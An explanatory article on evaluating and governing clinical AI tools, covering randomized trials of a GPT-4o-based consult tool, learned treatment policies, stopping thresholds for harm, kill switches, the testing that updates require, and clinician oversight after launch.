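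The 2025 study covered 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Physicians who reviewed visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. Better notes could explain some of this difference, because reviewers may find less fault with a better-documented visit.

The later randomized trial measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients whom 103 clinical officers saw at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to the tool and 51 the same records software without it. They randomized officers instead of patients, which is sensible because an officer who learns something from the tool will remember it when seeing the next patient.

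ReachMD reports that an expert panel judged treatment to have failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 2.0% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. But the tool improved documentation and treatment plans, and antibiotic-related costs were lower.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the failure rates alone can support. A rough 95% interval for the difference is from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. A more accurate interval would probably be wider, because patients seen by the same officer tend to have similar results. Each officer saw about 94 patients, so even a similarity of 0.01, on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for reworded test cases, would mean that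 the 9,691 patients provide only as much information as about 5,000 independent ones.

Detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would require about 73,000 patients in each group. Epocrates similarly reports that finding a modest benefit in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so a better decision often makes no difference within 14 days.

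The tool may still help some patients a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who said she would have sent a child home if AI Consult had not checked her work. She referred him instead, and a specialist confirmed a condition that may need surgery. Such cases can occur without changing the average, either because they are rare or because the tool misleads clinicians in other cases. The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which much newer models had overtaken by the time the results appeared in June 2026. A newer model might do better, but the trial provides no evidence either way.

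### Human trials of learned treatment policies

Very few learned policies have reached this stage. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found three human trials. In one of them, published in 2023, Wang and colleagues used a learned policy to dose insulin for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L.

The result is encouraging, and the trial was about the right size for a first stage. But it had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway because staff control meals and make sure patients receive their drugs. The trial shows that a learned policy can dose insulin under supervision, but it doesn't show that the policy does so better than doctors.

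Insulin is also an easier place to start than sepsis. A glucose test shows within hours whether a dose was too large, and staff can give sugar if it was. In sepsis, the policy's goal is survival at 90 days, which a quick rise in blood pressure doesn't reliably predict. An early sepsis study could therefore show that doctors can use a policy without obvious accidents, but showing that its doses save lives would require a large randomized trial.

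### Harm measures and stopping thresholds

Before launch, the hospital should agree on what would make it stop using the system. Deaths are a poor measure at first. With a mortality of 16%, a group of 50 patients would have about eight deaths on average, but anything from 3 to 13 would be unremarkable. The team needs to track events that are more frequent and easier to link to a recommendation, such as unsafe doses that the system suggested, unsafe doses that a doctor approved, and periods of dangerously low blood pressure after a doctor followed the advice.

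Suppose the hospital will accept unsafe recommendations in 1% of cases and decides to suspend the system if a third one occurs within the first 100 cases. If the true rate is 1%, this rule will stop an acceptable system about 8% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it will stop the system 88% of the time. The team can act on the third event without waiting for the hundredth case. Stopping after a single event would catch the worse system almost every time, but would also stop the acceptable one 63% of the time.

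If even one patient suffers severe harm after a doctor follows the system's recommendation, the hospital should suspend the system before investigating the cause. A doctor who isn't involved in the project should decide whether an event meets this criterion, since the project team has a reason to blame the patient's illness.

### Switching the system off and carrying on without it

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design the off switch before an AI tool launches. A technical switch helps little if the night charge nurse doesn't know who may use it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions that need an owner: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

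Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. Any clinician should be able to reject a recommendation, and the senior doctor or nurse on duty should be able to suspend the system for the whole unit without asking its supplier. Restarting it should require a named clinician and a data scientist to agree that they have found the cause of the problem and tested the repair.

Staff also need to see that the system is off. A sepsis alarm that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no sepsis, so a nurse could wrongly take its silence as reassurance. The screen should clearly show that no alerts are coming, and nurses should return to screening by hand at fixed times. For a dosing system, someone has to review each infusion that a doctor set using its advice, because turning off the software doesn't change the pump. The hospital can practise by switching the system off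 for an announced shift every few months. If staff struggle, they have come to depend on the system more than the intended-use statement assumed.

### Updates that restart testing

A team should also decide in advance how much testing each kind of change requires, because a supplier will usually describe an update as minor. Nolla's agreement with Utah allows changes to its methods and safety protocol only if all parties approve them in writing. A hospital could ask its supplier for something similar, with a schedule like this:

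| Change | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| New model, retraining or new prompt | Hazard tests and fixed test cases, then a silent run, then a small group of users |
| New laboratory method, monitor or records software | Comparison of live inputs with training data, then a silent run |
| New alarm threshold | Recalculation from stored scores, then a check of staff workload |
| New ward, type of user or patient group | Intended use and hazards, then every test that depends on them |
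| New treatment guideline | Clinician review of the recommendations it affects |
| New wording or layout on the screen | The test with planted errors |

When a supplier hosts the language model, the contract should also require the supplier to notify the hospital before changing it, since the hospital can't test an update it doesn't know about.

### Oversight after launch

Clinicians still need to oversee the AI after the staged release ends, but hospitals may not be organized for this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight, though nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

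The article's headline also overstates the finding. A hospital may monitor a system without describing this in a research paper, especially one written soon after launch. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and none reported formal oversight, about a fifth of all such studies could plausibly still report it.

Outside monitoring is at an early stage too. ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, has received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this in November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has received the first ones.

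Pooled reports could reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once. But they can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how often staff used the system. They also depend on a clinician recognizing that the software was wrong. Schabacker questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides, using the example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray that software has already interpreted. After launch, a hospital can check how much protection its own review provides by having a second clinician review a random sample of cases each month without seeing the software's output.
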